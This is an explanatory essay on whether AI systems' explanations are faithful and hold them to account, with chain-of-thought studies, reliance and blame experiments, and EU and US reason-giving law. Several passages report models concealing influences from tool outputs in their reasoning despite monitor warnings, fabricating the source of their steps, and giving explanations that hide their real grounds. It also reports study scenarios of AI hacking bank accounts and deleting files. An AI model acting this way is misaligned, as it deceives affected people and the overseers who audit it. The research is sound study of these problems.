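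Barez and colleagues ask that an explanation identify all the causally important factors and how they relate, not that it list every computation. They acknowledge the criticism of hint tests but consider any notable rate of unfaithfulness dangerous, because people rely on chains of thought. In 217 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought, they found that the methods or safety arguments relied on the text as a true account of the model's computation. The same was true of 14 of 35 medical papers. They still recommend chains of thought for communication and monitoring, and Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all chains of thought are faithful. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since both want people to check chains of thought by several methods.

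In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad rather than as the model's account of itself. A model that needs the scratchpad for some piece of reasoning will probably leave traces of that reasoning there. To test this, METR gave models mathematics problems that were too hard for them, along with clues to the answers. Some clues stated the answer, while others took some work to decipher.

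METR counted an account as faithful, in a relaxed sense, if it either acknowledged the clue or showed every major step of the reasoning. In one of its illustrations, the model claims to have seen in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then carries out the rest of the clue's arithmetic. This account counts as faithful because it shows the steps, even though it lies about where they came from. In 21,272 runs where the models could not use the clue without writing out their reasoning, METR found three in which a model may have neither shown its steps nor mentioned the clue. METR also had another model read the reasoning, without seeing the clue, and judge whether a clue had supplied the answer. It correctly identified 99.3% of the cases in which one had, and 96.2% of those in which the model had solved the problem itself.

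This helps an auditor watching for elaborate misconduct, which a model would have trouble planning without writing anything down. It helps the claimant less, because she can do little with an account that attributes her suspension to a dream. The improper ground in her case could also be simple, since an agent can take an address flag into account without writing out its reasoning. METR's detector did nearly as well on simple clues, but the problems were too hard for the models to solve without the clue, which probably made its use easier to detect. In a benefits case, though, proper and improper grounds can lead to the same ordinary-looking suspension.

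### Influences that arrive through tools

In most of these tests, the hint is part of the question. An AI agent, however, gets much of its information by searching files, reading emails and querying databases. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called FACE-Eval to check whether it matters where the hint appears.

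In one scenario, the model deals with a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees and receives evidence that the user is liberal or conservative. This evidence appears either in the user's message or, in the same words, in a tool's output, as if the model had looked up the user's emails or notes. It may be a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as browsing history, from which the model must infer them. Gema and colleagues looked at answers that took the user's side when the same model had not taken a side without the evidence. They then checked whether the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor the answer.

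All 15 open-weight models recorded this decision less often when the evidence came through a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the user's views. The models included large recent ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, so the problem has persisted as models have improved.

Models were more likely to tailor their responses to information without recording it when the information came from a tool than when it came from the user's message. Instructions did not reliably close this gap. When Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute each relevant piece of information to its source, the gap narrowed for seven models and widened for four. For four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models became less open about using the user's message. Warning the models that a monitor would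 read their reasoning had no consistent effect.

Gema and colleagues also used another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to score transcripts for tailoring. Given one tailored and one untailored transcript, it would score the tailored one higher about 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Including the chain of thought along with the answer did not detectably improve its scoring when the evidence had come through a tool.

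The researchers wrote the single tool call themselves and had the model continue from there, so these were not full agent runs. The test also measures whether a model reports that it tailored an answer, which is slightly different from showing what caused the answer. Even so, the test is closer to the benefits agent's situation than an exam question is. Nearly all the agent's information about the claimant comes from a file, and these models were least likely to report tailoring an answer when the information came from a file.

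Training may work better than instructions. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, inserted words or phrases into questions and checked whether each one changed a model's decision. They rewarded the model for mentioning insertions that changed its decision and for leaving out those that didn't. On a scale where 0 means that what the model mentions is unrelated to what influenced it and 1 means a perfect match, the scores of two small models rose from near zero to as high as 0.664, and to 0.691 on a kind of question they had not trained on.

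But a model that had learned to disclose random words did not reliably learn to disclose a user's opinion, or the reverse. If the software company trained its agent to report one kind of influence, it would still have to test whether the agent reported others. Cheah and colleagues also found that ordinary supervised training taught the models to predict which insertions would change their decisions, but not to mention those insertions in their explanations. A model may therefore have usable information about an influence that its explanation leaves out.

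### Supplying the fact that was missing

Another way to test a chain of thought is to edit it and see whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not need the reasoning. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested Claude models this way by cutting the reasoning short, adding mistakes and paraphrasing it. The results varied a great deal from task to task. Barez and colleagues point out that the edited text may be unlike anything the model would write, so a changed answer may show only that the edit confused the model.

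Rastogi tests the stated reason without altering the model's own words. When a model says it rejected an option because some fact was missing, he supplies the fact and asks again. The options are entries in quiz questions, each with a short profile, not people applying for something.

For one question, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to choose which of two films, *The Hole* or *Nootrukku Nooru*, had the director who died later. It was given profiles of six films and chose *Nootrukku Nooru*. Its stated reason for ruling out another film on the list, *The Hole in the Wall*, was that the profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi then added a sentence saying that the director had died in 2010. It did not matter that this was false, because the model's stated reason was only that the information was missing.

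He also tried an irrelevant sentence about a Chilean football season, to check that any change came from the missing fact. He then added each sentence to *The Subterraneans*, a film the model had not mentioned.

| Sentence added | Film whose profile received it | Model's new choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | *Nootrukku Nooru* |
| Director's death | *The Hole in the Wall* | *The Hole in the Wall* |
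| Football season | *The Hole in the Wall* | *Nootrukku Nooru* |
| Director's death | *The Subterraneans* | *Nootrukku Nooru* |
| Football season | *The Subterraneans* | *Nootrukku Nooru* |

Here the stated reason seems to have affected the model's choice. The model switched only when a new sentence gave the rejected film the fact it had supposedly lacked, and the model cited that sentence as its reason.

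The overall results are much less clear. In about 380 comparisons, with three models and four options per question, the missing fact led the model to choose the rejected option 25 times when the irrelevant sentence did not. The reverse happened seven times. That difference is too large to attribute to chance, but in nearly 350 comparisons the two sentences had the same effect. With three other models, the counts were 10 and 6, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With six options, they were 32 and 15, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after Rastogi corrected for the number of statistical tests he ran.

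Rastogi's strongest result came from adding an irrelevant sentence instead of the missing fact. With six options, adding it to the rejected runner-up drew the choice to that option in 36 cases where adding it to an unmentioned option did not attract the choice. The reverse happened in nine cases. Adding almost any text to the runner-up can apparently change the decision. The sentences also differed in how naturally they fitted the profile, and the main effect weakened when Rastogi compared only the closest matches. He concludes that it is still unknown whether the stated reason caused the original decision.

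In a pilot with three models and 40 questions, about 32% of specific complaints named a fact as missing when the profile contained it. Anyone can refute such a complaint by reading the profile, without a theory of how the model works.

The models in these experiments had between 3 and 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, while the largest in FACE-Eval has 1.6 trillion. The rates may be quite different for the models that companies use as agents. In 17.1% of the responses Rastogi could check, an early version of his scoring software recorded that a model had chosen the option it had just rejected. If he hadn't corrected this error, he would have reported six significant results instead of four.

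The claimant could try the same thing by sending the office her correct payroll record. If the agent then restored her payment, that would support the letter, though any new document might have prompted a fresh look. If the agent kept the payment suspended, the office would have to explain what else was preventing it. The original reason could still be true, since a decision can have several grounds, but the claimant would know that the letter had left something out and could ask about it.

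### Predicting the next decision

A true reason should also help people predict what the system will do in similar cases. If the agent suspends payments because of payroll mismatches, it should keep paying a claimant whose records match. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a test.

They give a model a case, such as a patient's details, and ask whether the patient has heart disease and why. A second model, the predictor, sees the case and the answer, then guesses what the first model will say about a patient who differs in at most two respects. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. If the predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 76% with them, the explanations have removed a fifth of its errors. In general, the score is

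$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases from health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations made its answers easier to predict, correcting a net 11% to 36.5% of the predictors' errors. Explanations from other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that models have some access to what drives their decisions, contrary to what Herrewijnen and colleagues argue.

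The study was partly a response to the hint tests, which work only if a model takes the hint. Anthropic wrote in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it did not "currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Mayne and colleagues expect such failures to disappear as models improve, although FACE-Eval still found plenty of unreported influence in open-weight models later in 2026. The prediction test's advantage is that it does not depend on a model doing anything wrong.

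It also shows that explanations can mislead. For 5% to 15% of them, depending on the model, all five predictors that read the explanation guessed wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to either drive straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It drove on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men, though nobody could have told from its first explanation alone that the pedestrians' sex mattered. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

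Unlike that example, most of the failures did not look like concealed bias. When models predicted people's incomes, for instance, their explanations were most often misleading about the effects of education and occupation. They were no more misleading than usual about sex or race. Mayne and colleagues think the models mainly have trouble putting complicated judgements into words. That makes deliberate deception less likely, but a claimant can lose her appeal by relying on a clumsy explanation just as easily as by relying on a deceptive one.

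This approach is especially useful to an auditor because it doesn't require access to the model's internals. The auditor could use the reason in the claimant's letter to predict what the benefits agent would do with a few hundred similar files, then run those files through the agent to check. If the agent also suspended people whose payroll records matched but whose addresses had a flag, the letter's reason would be incomplete at best. Each file would need several runs because, as Herrewijnen and colleagues warn, a model can give different answers to the same input and may change its answer when someone removes a comma. The claimant cannot do this herself because she has only her own file, decision and letter.

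## Can anyone tell a sound justification from a merely persuasive one?

The claimant cannot run a few hundred files through the agent, but she and a tribunal can ask it questions. This questioning, the debate stage of accountability, helps only if it makes bad reasons look worse than good ones, and a bad justification may still seem sound only because it is well written.

### Cross-examining nine models

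Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, tested how well AI models defend moral decisions under questioning. They used 200 ambiguous dilemmas, in which no option is clearly right, from MoralChoice, a collection of invented moral scenarios. They scored how well each model defended whatever verdict it reached, since these dilemmas have no answer key.

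The method draws on work by Douglas Walton and colleagues, who catalogued common types of argument and the critical questions that can defeat each one. Suppose the benefits agent argues from the office's established rule of suspending payments when records do not match. The critical questions would include whether the rule covers this claimant and whether her case is an exception. If the agent argued from consequences instead, someone should ask how likely those consequences are.

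Each model gave its verdict, the reasoning that led to it and a justification for the reader. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the main type of argument in the reasoning and in the justification, and adapted the critical questions to the dilemma, which the model under test then answered. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judged the answers by the philosopher Trudy Govier's three criteria: the claims must be acceptable (reasonable to believe), relevant to the conclusion and sufficient grounds for it. They also scored each defence as a whole.

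Models failed at least one criterion in 18.2% of the 6,778 scored defences, and two of the nine models accounted for about two-thirds of the failures.

| Model | Defences that failed | Dilemmas with the same type of argument before and after the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.0% | Unknown (encrypted reasoning) |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 3.3% | 79.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.3% | 78.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 7.5% | 78.5% |
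| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3% | 79.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 11.3% | 77.0% |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 12.8% | 66.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 50.6% | 58.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.8% | 62.5% |

When the models' defences failed, the usual reason was that their claims did not sufficiently support their conclusions. The models seldom contradicted themselves outright and almost never gave irrelevant answers. Weak defences were about as long as strong ones but contained more words like "might" and "perhaps". When questioned, the models tended to weaken their claims.

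That is not always a fault. If the claimant says that the payroll record belongs to another woman, the agent ought to admit that it might. Yet a model that stood by its first answer could score better on this test than one that admitted this. Henselmans and colleagues point out that conceding a point is legitimate when a model answers to someone who can accept or reject its reasons, but that nobody in their invented dilemmas could do so. Claude's high failure rate may therefore be partly due to candour.

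The two judges agreed 89.6% of the time on whether a defence had failed, and people reviewed the other cases. But the judges disagreed on 29% of Claude's defences and 30% of Llama's, so they were least reliable on the models with most of the failures. Claude also judged its own defences, although GPT-5.4 judged them about as harshly. Llama often ignored the required format, so the software treated its whole response as reasoning. The ranking of the models therefore deserves little weight. There is better evidence that most of them can answer pointed questions about their own arguments.

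### Coherent, but not necessarily true or right

A defence can answer every critical question and still rest on a falsehood. In these dilemmas the scenario supplied the facts, and the judges checked the defence against them. The claimant, however, disputes the facts. The agent could correctly say that the rule requires a suspension, that the mismatch is large and that no exception applies, and all of this would be consistent with her file even if the payroll record belonged to someone else.

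A good defence also doesn't show that a decision was right. The test deliberately lets one model argue from consequences and another from duty, and two models could score well while defending opposite verdicts. That is reasonable for dilemmas on which thoughtful people disagree. But a tribunal has to decide whether the office should have stopped the rent money, and it may hear a coherent case on each side.

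The critical questions also depend on which argument the model presents. If the letter cites payroll records, the questions will be about payroll records, and nobody will ask about the address flag unless they already suspect it.

The test does catch defences that contradict themselves or misdescribe the case, which can save a forum some time. But Henselmans and colleagues note that in related work the same models failed tests of coherence when they made moral decisions as agents, so a model may be able to defend a verdict even if it can't make moral decisions consistently.

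### What hidden reasoning takes from the forum

Henselmans and colleagues found that all eight models whose reasoning they could score defended the rougher reasoning that came before the verdict better than their polished justification. The advantage was small, at most 0.037 on any criterion on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of it may come from the set-up, because a model could see both texts when defending its reasoning but only the justification when defending its justification. Length does not seem to explain the advantage, since Claude defended its reasoning better even though that reasoning was available only as a summary shorter than its justification.

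The reasoning and the justification also often relied on different types of argument, in at least a fifth of the dilemmas for each of the eight models. Arguments from consequences made up about 8% of the reasoning texts and 16% of the justifications. Henselmans and colleagues suggest that consequences are easier to defend in a short text for a reader. One model sorted all the arguments, so some of the changes may come from its inconsistency, but random errors would not obviously make consequences more common in the justifications.

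Suppose the benefits agent suspended the payment mainly to protect public money, but told the claimant in its letter that an overpayment would leave her in debt. She might prove that she could easily repay any overpayment and still not get the payment restored, because her debt was not the agent's main concern. The reasoning text might have shown her which argument to answer.

GPT-5.4 had the fewest failures, but its reasoning was encrypted, so nobody outside OpenAI could compare its answers with the reasoning that preceded them. For Claude and Gemini, the researchers had only the providers' summaries, which can misrepresent the reasoning. A forum in this position can check whether a justification is coherent, but not whether the model used the same argument to reach its decision. It also has to work with the text that models defended less well.

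### Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

Most forums are made up of people, who may be easier to persuade than a pair of judges with a scoring sheet. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong. Some researchers call this "adversarial helpfulness" because the explanation helps a wrong answer look right.

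Most of the experiments study people who choose an answer with advice from an AI system, rather than tribunals reviewing a decision, but both have to decide whether to accept what the system says. People rely on advice appropriately when they follow right advice and override wrong advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines overreliance as accepting incorrect output or inappropriately leaving a decision to the system, and gives the example of a doctor who accepts a diagnosis without checking it against the patient's symptoms.

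To find out what an explanation contributes, researchers need to compare advice that has one with advice that doesn't. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2021) compared people who had no AI help, people who saw only a prediction, and people who saw a prediction with an explanation. Seeing a prediction tended to improve decisions, with or without an explanation. Without the prediction-only group, the researchers might have attributed the prediction's effect to the explanation.

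More recent evidence suggests that this happens easily. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of many experiments and found that adding explanations to AI advice does little to improve people's performance. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains.

In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations had a small average benefit but did not seem to help people more when the advice was wrong. Explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when participants received one combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when the advice was divided by the type of input it came from. When the advice was wrong, participants correctly overrode it 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% of the time with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

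The explanations did not noticeably help people recognise wrong advice. They made people somewhat more willing to follow any advice, which improves results as long as the advice is usually right. Splitting the advice into parts made people measurably less likely to override it when it was wrong, so giving them more detail is not a safe remedy.

People may mistake a persuasive justification for a sound one partly because they treat the existence of an explanation as evidence of competence. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants did this instead of judging each explanation by its content. It also describes a neuroradiology study in which detailed, fluent rationales from GPT-4 encouraged people to defer to wrong recommendations. Length may add to the effect. According to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), earlier studies found that people tend to believe plausible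 long explanations without closely examining their accuracy or logic.

### When explanations do help

Some of the most encouraging results come from medicine. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviewed 34 studies that measured clinical decisions. Of these, 23 reported better diagnostic performance and four found no significant change. In one study, explanations that showed example cases raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. In another, accuracy in neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI assistance that included a picture highlighting the important parts of the image, though this gain may have come more from the assistance than from the picture.

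The same review found that explanations increased clinicians' trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments. That is good only if the systems deserve the trust. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites a review of 73 papers, which found that trust, understanding, usefulness and performance are related but not interchangeable. A hospital that asked its doctors whether they liked the explanations would not learn whether the doctors were catching more mistakes.

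*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reviews research in which explanations often increased clinicians' trust in highly effective systems and reduced it in error-prone ones, as they are supposed to. But explanations also sometimes made clinicians more likely to accept incorrect recommendations. Clinicians often could not reliably tell good recommendations from bad ones, and their own performance fell substantially when the AI was wrong.

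The type of explanation can matter. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes two experiments in which Chen and colleagues compared ways of explaining a system's classifications. One method highlighted the parts of a case that most influenced the system, and the other showed similar cases. Only the similar cases improved people's overall performance. A plausible reason is that people can compare cases for themselves, whereas highlighting shows what influenced the system but not whether its conclusion was right.

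Experts can also compare an explanation with their own judgement. DHInsights reports a study in which trained clinicians resisted AI explanations that did not match their judgement and often used explanations to examine their own decisions critically. The explanations did not make them more accurate. Their diagnoses improved by 25.8% with the AI's prediction alone and by 17.7% when an explanation was added, a difference that was not statistically significant. But their confidence became a better guide to whether they were right. That is useful in a tribunal too, because a member who knows she is unsure can ask for the payroll record.

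People without training can sometimes use an explanation to find a mistake. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* studied how members of the public understood radiology reports. On some tasks, participants working alone and the AI both gave wrong answers, but participants' judgement shifted to the correct answer when they saw the explanation for the AI's prediction. The explanation apparently led them to reconsider both their own answer and the AI's.

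These results suggest that people benefit from an explanation when they can check it against something they know. The claimant can check a letter that cites payroll records. If the letter said only that her "overall risk profile" had changed, she would have nothing to check, however carefully the agent elaborated.

An office can also change how people receive explanations. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* recommends requiring people to answer a question such as "Why might this AI recommendation be wrong?" before they accept an explanation. *Adjust for Trust* proposes offering supporting explanations when people's trust in the system is low, since people who already trust it may not read them critically. Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that models set out evidence for and against each option and leave the decision to a person. In the claimant's case, the agent would then have to list any reasons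 to doubt that the payroll record was hers, such as a different date of birth. That would be more useful to a tribunal than another paragraph defending the suspension, provided the agent had looked for such reasons.

### Does explaining a harm move the blame?

A justification can affect whom people hold responsible as well as whether they accept a decision. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) argues that a system's explanations may draw blame away from the people who built it.

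One argument begins with Scanlon's view that blaming someone involves judging the reasons they acted on. When an AI system appears to give reasons for a decision, people may see it as an agent that acted on those reasons. They may also believe that it acted intentionally or that it could have prevented the harm, and both beliefs tend to increase blame. Explanations that people want so they can trace responsibility to developers could then lead them to blame the system itself.

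People could also blame those affected by the decision. Some explanations tell a person what would have changed the result, for instance that she would have got a loan if she had offered more collateral. This suggests that she had control over the decision, although she may have had no collateral to offer and had no say in how the system weighed it. Designers choose what the explanations contain, so they could deliberately emphasise the system's role or the applicant's and leave out their own.

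A year later, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, tested whether explanations change who gets the blame. In the first of their three experiments, a company's AI hiring system rejected a woman who had applied to be a software developer. Some participants read no explanation, some read that she lacked experience, and some read that the system had rejected her because she was a woman. They then rated how much blame the system, its developer and the company deserved. In the other two experiments, an AI system gave a hospital patient low priority, and in some versions the patient died.

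In the three experiments, which had 1,153 participants in total, an ordinary explanation did not change how much people blamed the system, its developer or its user. A discriminatory explanation made people blame the developer more and, to a lesser extent, the organisation using the system, but it had almost no effect on how much they blamed the system itself. People who thought it made sense to blame the system also tended to blame its developer more, so the system did not draw blame away from the developer.

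This is evidence against the simplest version of the 2022 argument. It also suggests that explanations can direct blame to the right people when they reveal improper grounds for a decision. But a developer has little incentive to build a system that admits to discrimination. If the agent suspended the claimant's payment because of her address and the letter cited payroll records, its readers would see an ordinary explanation, and ordinary explanations did not shift blame in these experiments.

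The experiments used brief explanations in fictional cases, and no participant questioned an agent that answered back or apologised. The 2023 paper mentions an earlier study in which a machine's explanation of its mistake reduced the blame on its users. An agent that converses with people might therefore still protect those around it from blame.

Explanation and justification may also have different effects. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three experiments, with 3,596 participants, about robots that had to break one norm to follow another. Justifications, which named the norms and values the action upheld, reduced people's disapproval and restored their trust more than mere explanations did. They worked even on people who disagreed with the action. Participants still blamed the robot for the action but thought better of its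 general ability to make decisions.

The researchers present this as a tool that robots should use, but for the forum it is a reason for caution. A justification that appeals to shared values would presumably soften disapproval even if those values played no part in the decision. A claimant who reads that the office suspended her payment "to protect funds for families in need" may be less angry and less likely to appeal, while the wrong payroll record stays in her file.

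People often blame AI systems even without an explanation. In an experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a user asked an AI system to make money, and it hacked bank accounts to do so. Participants blamed the system more than the user. That seems fair to the user, who had asked for nothing harmful, but the experiment didn't include a developer they could blame. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, people held a driver less responsible for a crash when an AI assistant was active, and held the assistant more responsible.

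It is less clear whether people do this because they think of the AI as having a mind. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* found that seeing a mind in an AI system increases the blame people place on it, which fits the mechanism Lima and colleagues proposed in 2022. But *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found at most a weak link between how much fault people assigned to an AI system and how much they thought the AI systems they used could plan, control themselves or feel pain.

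Nguyen and colleagues also examined how people assign blame when the AI cannot bear it. They asked 199 people in the United States to act as jurors in cases such as a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. In the data case, one juror gave the AI 65% of the fault for deleting files without checking with anyone, and saw no separate fault in the company because it "wasn't directly involved in the deletion".

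The researchers then told the jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. In 71 of the 97 sets of answers that had blamed the AI, some of the AI's share went to the user, the victim or both instead of the company. One juror had first assigned 40% to the company, 35% to the user, 15% to the AI and 10% to the victim. The second time, the juror lowered the company's share to 30% and assigned 45% to the user and 25% to the victim.

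The figure of 71 is based on the assumption that the company should inherit all of the AI's fault. Some jurors may instead have scaled up everyone's share in proportion, which raises the victim's percentage even if the jurors' view of the victim hasn't changed. Even allowing for that, blame shifted towards the victim or the user in 26 of 95 sets of answers.

The study did not test explanations, so it does not show that they turn affected people into scapegoats. But it does show that some people will blame a victim for part of what they first saw as the AI's fault, and the wording of a letter could encourage this. If the claimant's letter ended with "To avoid future suspensions, please keep your employment details up to date", it would sound helpful while suggesting that the mistake was hers.

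## What do legal duties to give reasons achieve?

An office can word a letter giving reasons however it likes unless a law sets out what the letter must contain. Several laws do, and all of them place the duty on an organisation rather than on the AI system.

| Law | Who owes the reason | To whom | What can follow if it is missing or false |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | The organisation that decides how to use the personal data | The person whom the data describe | An order to explain, a fine or compensation |
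| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer of a high-risk system | The person who suffers the decision | A complaint to a regulator, with penalties that depend on the country |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The lender | The unsuccessful applicant | Damages, or action by a regulator |
| US Constitution (due process) | A public body | Someone who stands to lose liberty or property | A court can stop the practice |

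### A phone contract for €10 a month

The GDPR gives people a right of access to the data that organisations hold about them. If a fully automated decision has legal or similarly serious effects, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether this includes a right to an explanation of a particular decision. The Court of Justice of the EU settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), ruling that it does.

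The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy enough. CK went to the data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain. The agency, which had said roughly that it gave certain social and demographic data equal weight, replied that a trade secret protected it from saying more. In October 2019 a federal court found the agency's explanation inadequate, and the decision became final.

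The agency still told her nothing more. When CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce the decision, the city refused, saying the agency had already done enough. She went to court again, and the new court saw clear signs that the agency had given her false information. That information showed that her credit standing was very good, yet she had been denied the contract because of the actual assessment.

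That court appointed an expert, who said CK needed to see her own data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that earned the same value. The expert said the agency should also list the scores it had produced under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

The Court of Justice required less detail than the expert wanted. Neither a formula nor a description of every step is enough, because an ordinary person could not easily follow them. It may be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result. But the agency must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied", so a plausible but unfaithful explanation breaks the law. If the real assessment differed from the result that CK received, the agency has to explain that too.

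The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. A company that claims secrecy must now give the material to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The same applies to information about other people, such as the list of scores. CK can check her own data for errors, but checking whether the explanation is true may depend on a regulator or court that can demand documents.

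By then more than five years had passed since the decision CK was trying to enforce. The Court of Justice of the EU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) states that the Court interprets EU law and does not decide the dispute itself. So the ruling sent her back to the court in Vienna.

### A correct explanation that misleads

Telling people what would have changed the result is appealing because it is short and gives them something to do, but it can mislead them. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan to a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. The bank tells her to increase her balance to $14,000 and apply again.

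She will naturally assume that $15,000 would also be enough, and that the advice will still hold two years later when she has saved the money. If the bank uses a complicated model, either assumption could be false. The model might approve her at $14,000 and refuse her at $15,000, or refuse her because she is now 34. The explanation would still have been correct for the one case it described. She cannot tell which kind of model the bank uses.

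Günther and colleagues propose that the bank attach a card stating what the applicant can and cannot conclude. In their example, based on old German credit data, the bank advises an applicant to save 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, any larger sum will also work as long as she does not open a checking account, but a new job or another dependant could change the result. The argument is mathematical, and they did not test whether the cards helped real applicants. Still, the bank is the right party to do this work, since it can examine its model and the applicant can't.

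### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The GDPR's right is weakest when a person takes part in the decision. An organisation can argue that a decision was not fully automated because an employee approved it. The Court of Justice limited this argument in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. But the decision may still fall outside the rule if an employee really weighs the score for herself.

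Article 86 of the AI Act is broader in this respect. It covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, according to the European Commission's current text (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and deciding who gets public benefits.

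The article applies only where other EU law, such as the GDPR, does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the article may have limited practical effect because of this restriction and because it covers only high-risk systems. *The Right to Explanation*, a legal analysis of the article, also finds it weak on enforceability and accountability.

It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses that Article 86 covers. It did not postpone Article 86 itself, which is in a different chapter. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the provisions legislators left unchanged began to apply on 2 August 2026.

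Article 86 formally applies now, but legislators postponed the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, so a deployer could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027. A court might disagree, but a claimant would be unwise to rely on the article before then. Systems already in use at that date fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

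Article 86 also names no penalty, and each member state sets its own penalties. A person can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator for the Act, but not all of these regulators are in place. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that about a year after the deadline for designating them, only five countries had notified the Commission of a final contact point, and three more had done so provisionally.

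The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) campaigned for Article 86 and now worries that it will achieve little. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) asks for guidelines under which deployers would explain significant decisions without being asked, and would promptly give reasons if they refused a request for an explanation. It also wants explanations detailed enough for people to recognise a breach of the law and complain about it. Otherwise, BEUC warns, the right may become "a purely formal obligation".

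### Why American lenders must give reasons

Since the 1970s, US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation, Regulation B, a lender must normally notify an applicant within 30 days. It must either state its specific reasons or tell her she can ask for them. It cannot say only that she failed to reach a qualifying score.

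The official commentary on Regulation B requires a lender's reasons to accurately describe the factors it considered. This is close to what the Court of Justice later required in the Austrian case. But the lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without telling her whether she has moved too often. That gives her part of the cause of the decision but no justification for it. If the lender breaks the rules, she can sue for her losses and, unless the lender is a public body, for up to $10,000 in punitive damages.

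The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applied these rules to AI in two circulars. In 2022 it told lenders that the complexity of their algorithms did not excuse vague reasons. In 2023 it added that a lender could not just tick the nearest item on a sample form if the real reason was something else. The Bureau can easily withdraw such guidance, and in May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents at once. But the lender's duty comes from the Act and Regulation B, neither of which makes an exception for AI.

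### The Houston teachers

The Houston teachers whose case Kun describes relied on the US Constitution, which bars public bodies from taking a person's property without due process, meaning a fair procedure. A teacher's contract can count as property. A secret algorithm from the company SAS scored the teachers by comparing their pupils' test results with the results it predicted. The school district did not check the scores, and an expert the teachers hired could not reproduce them.

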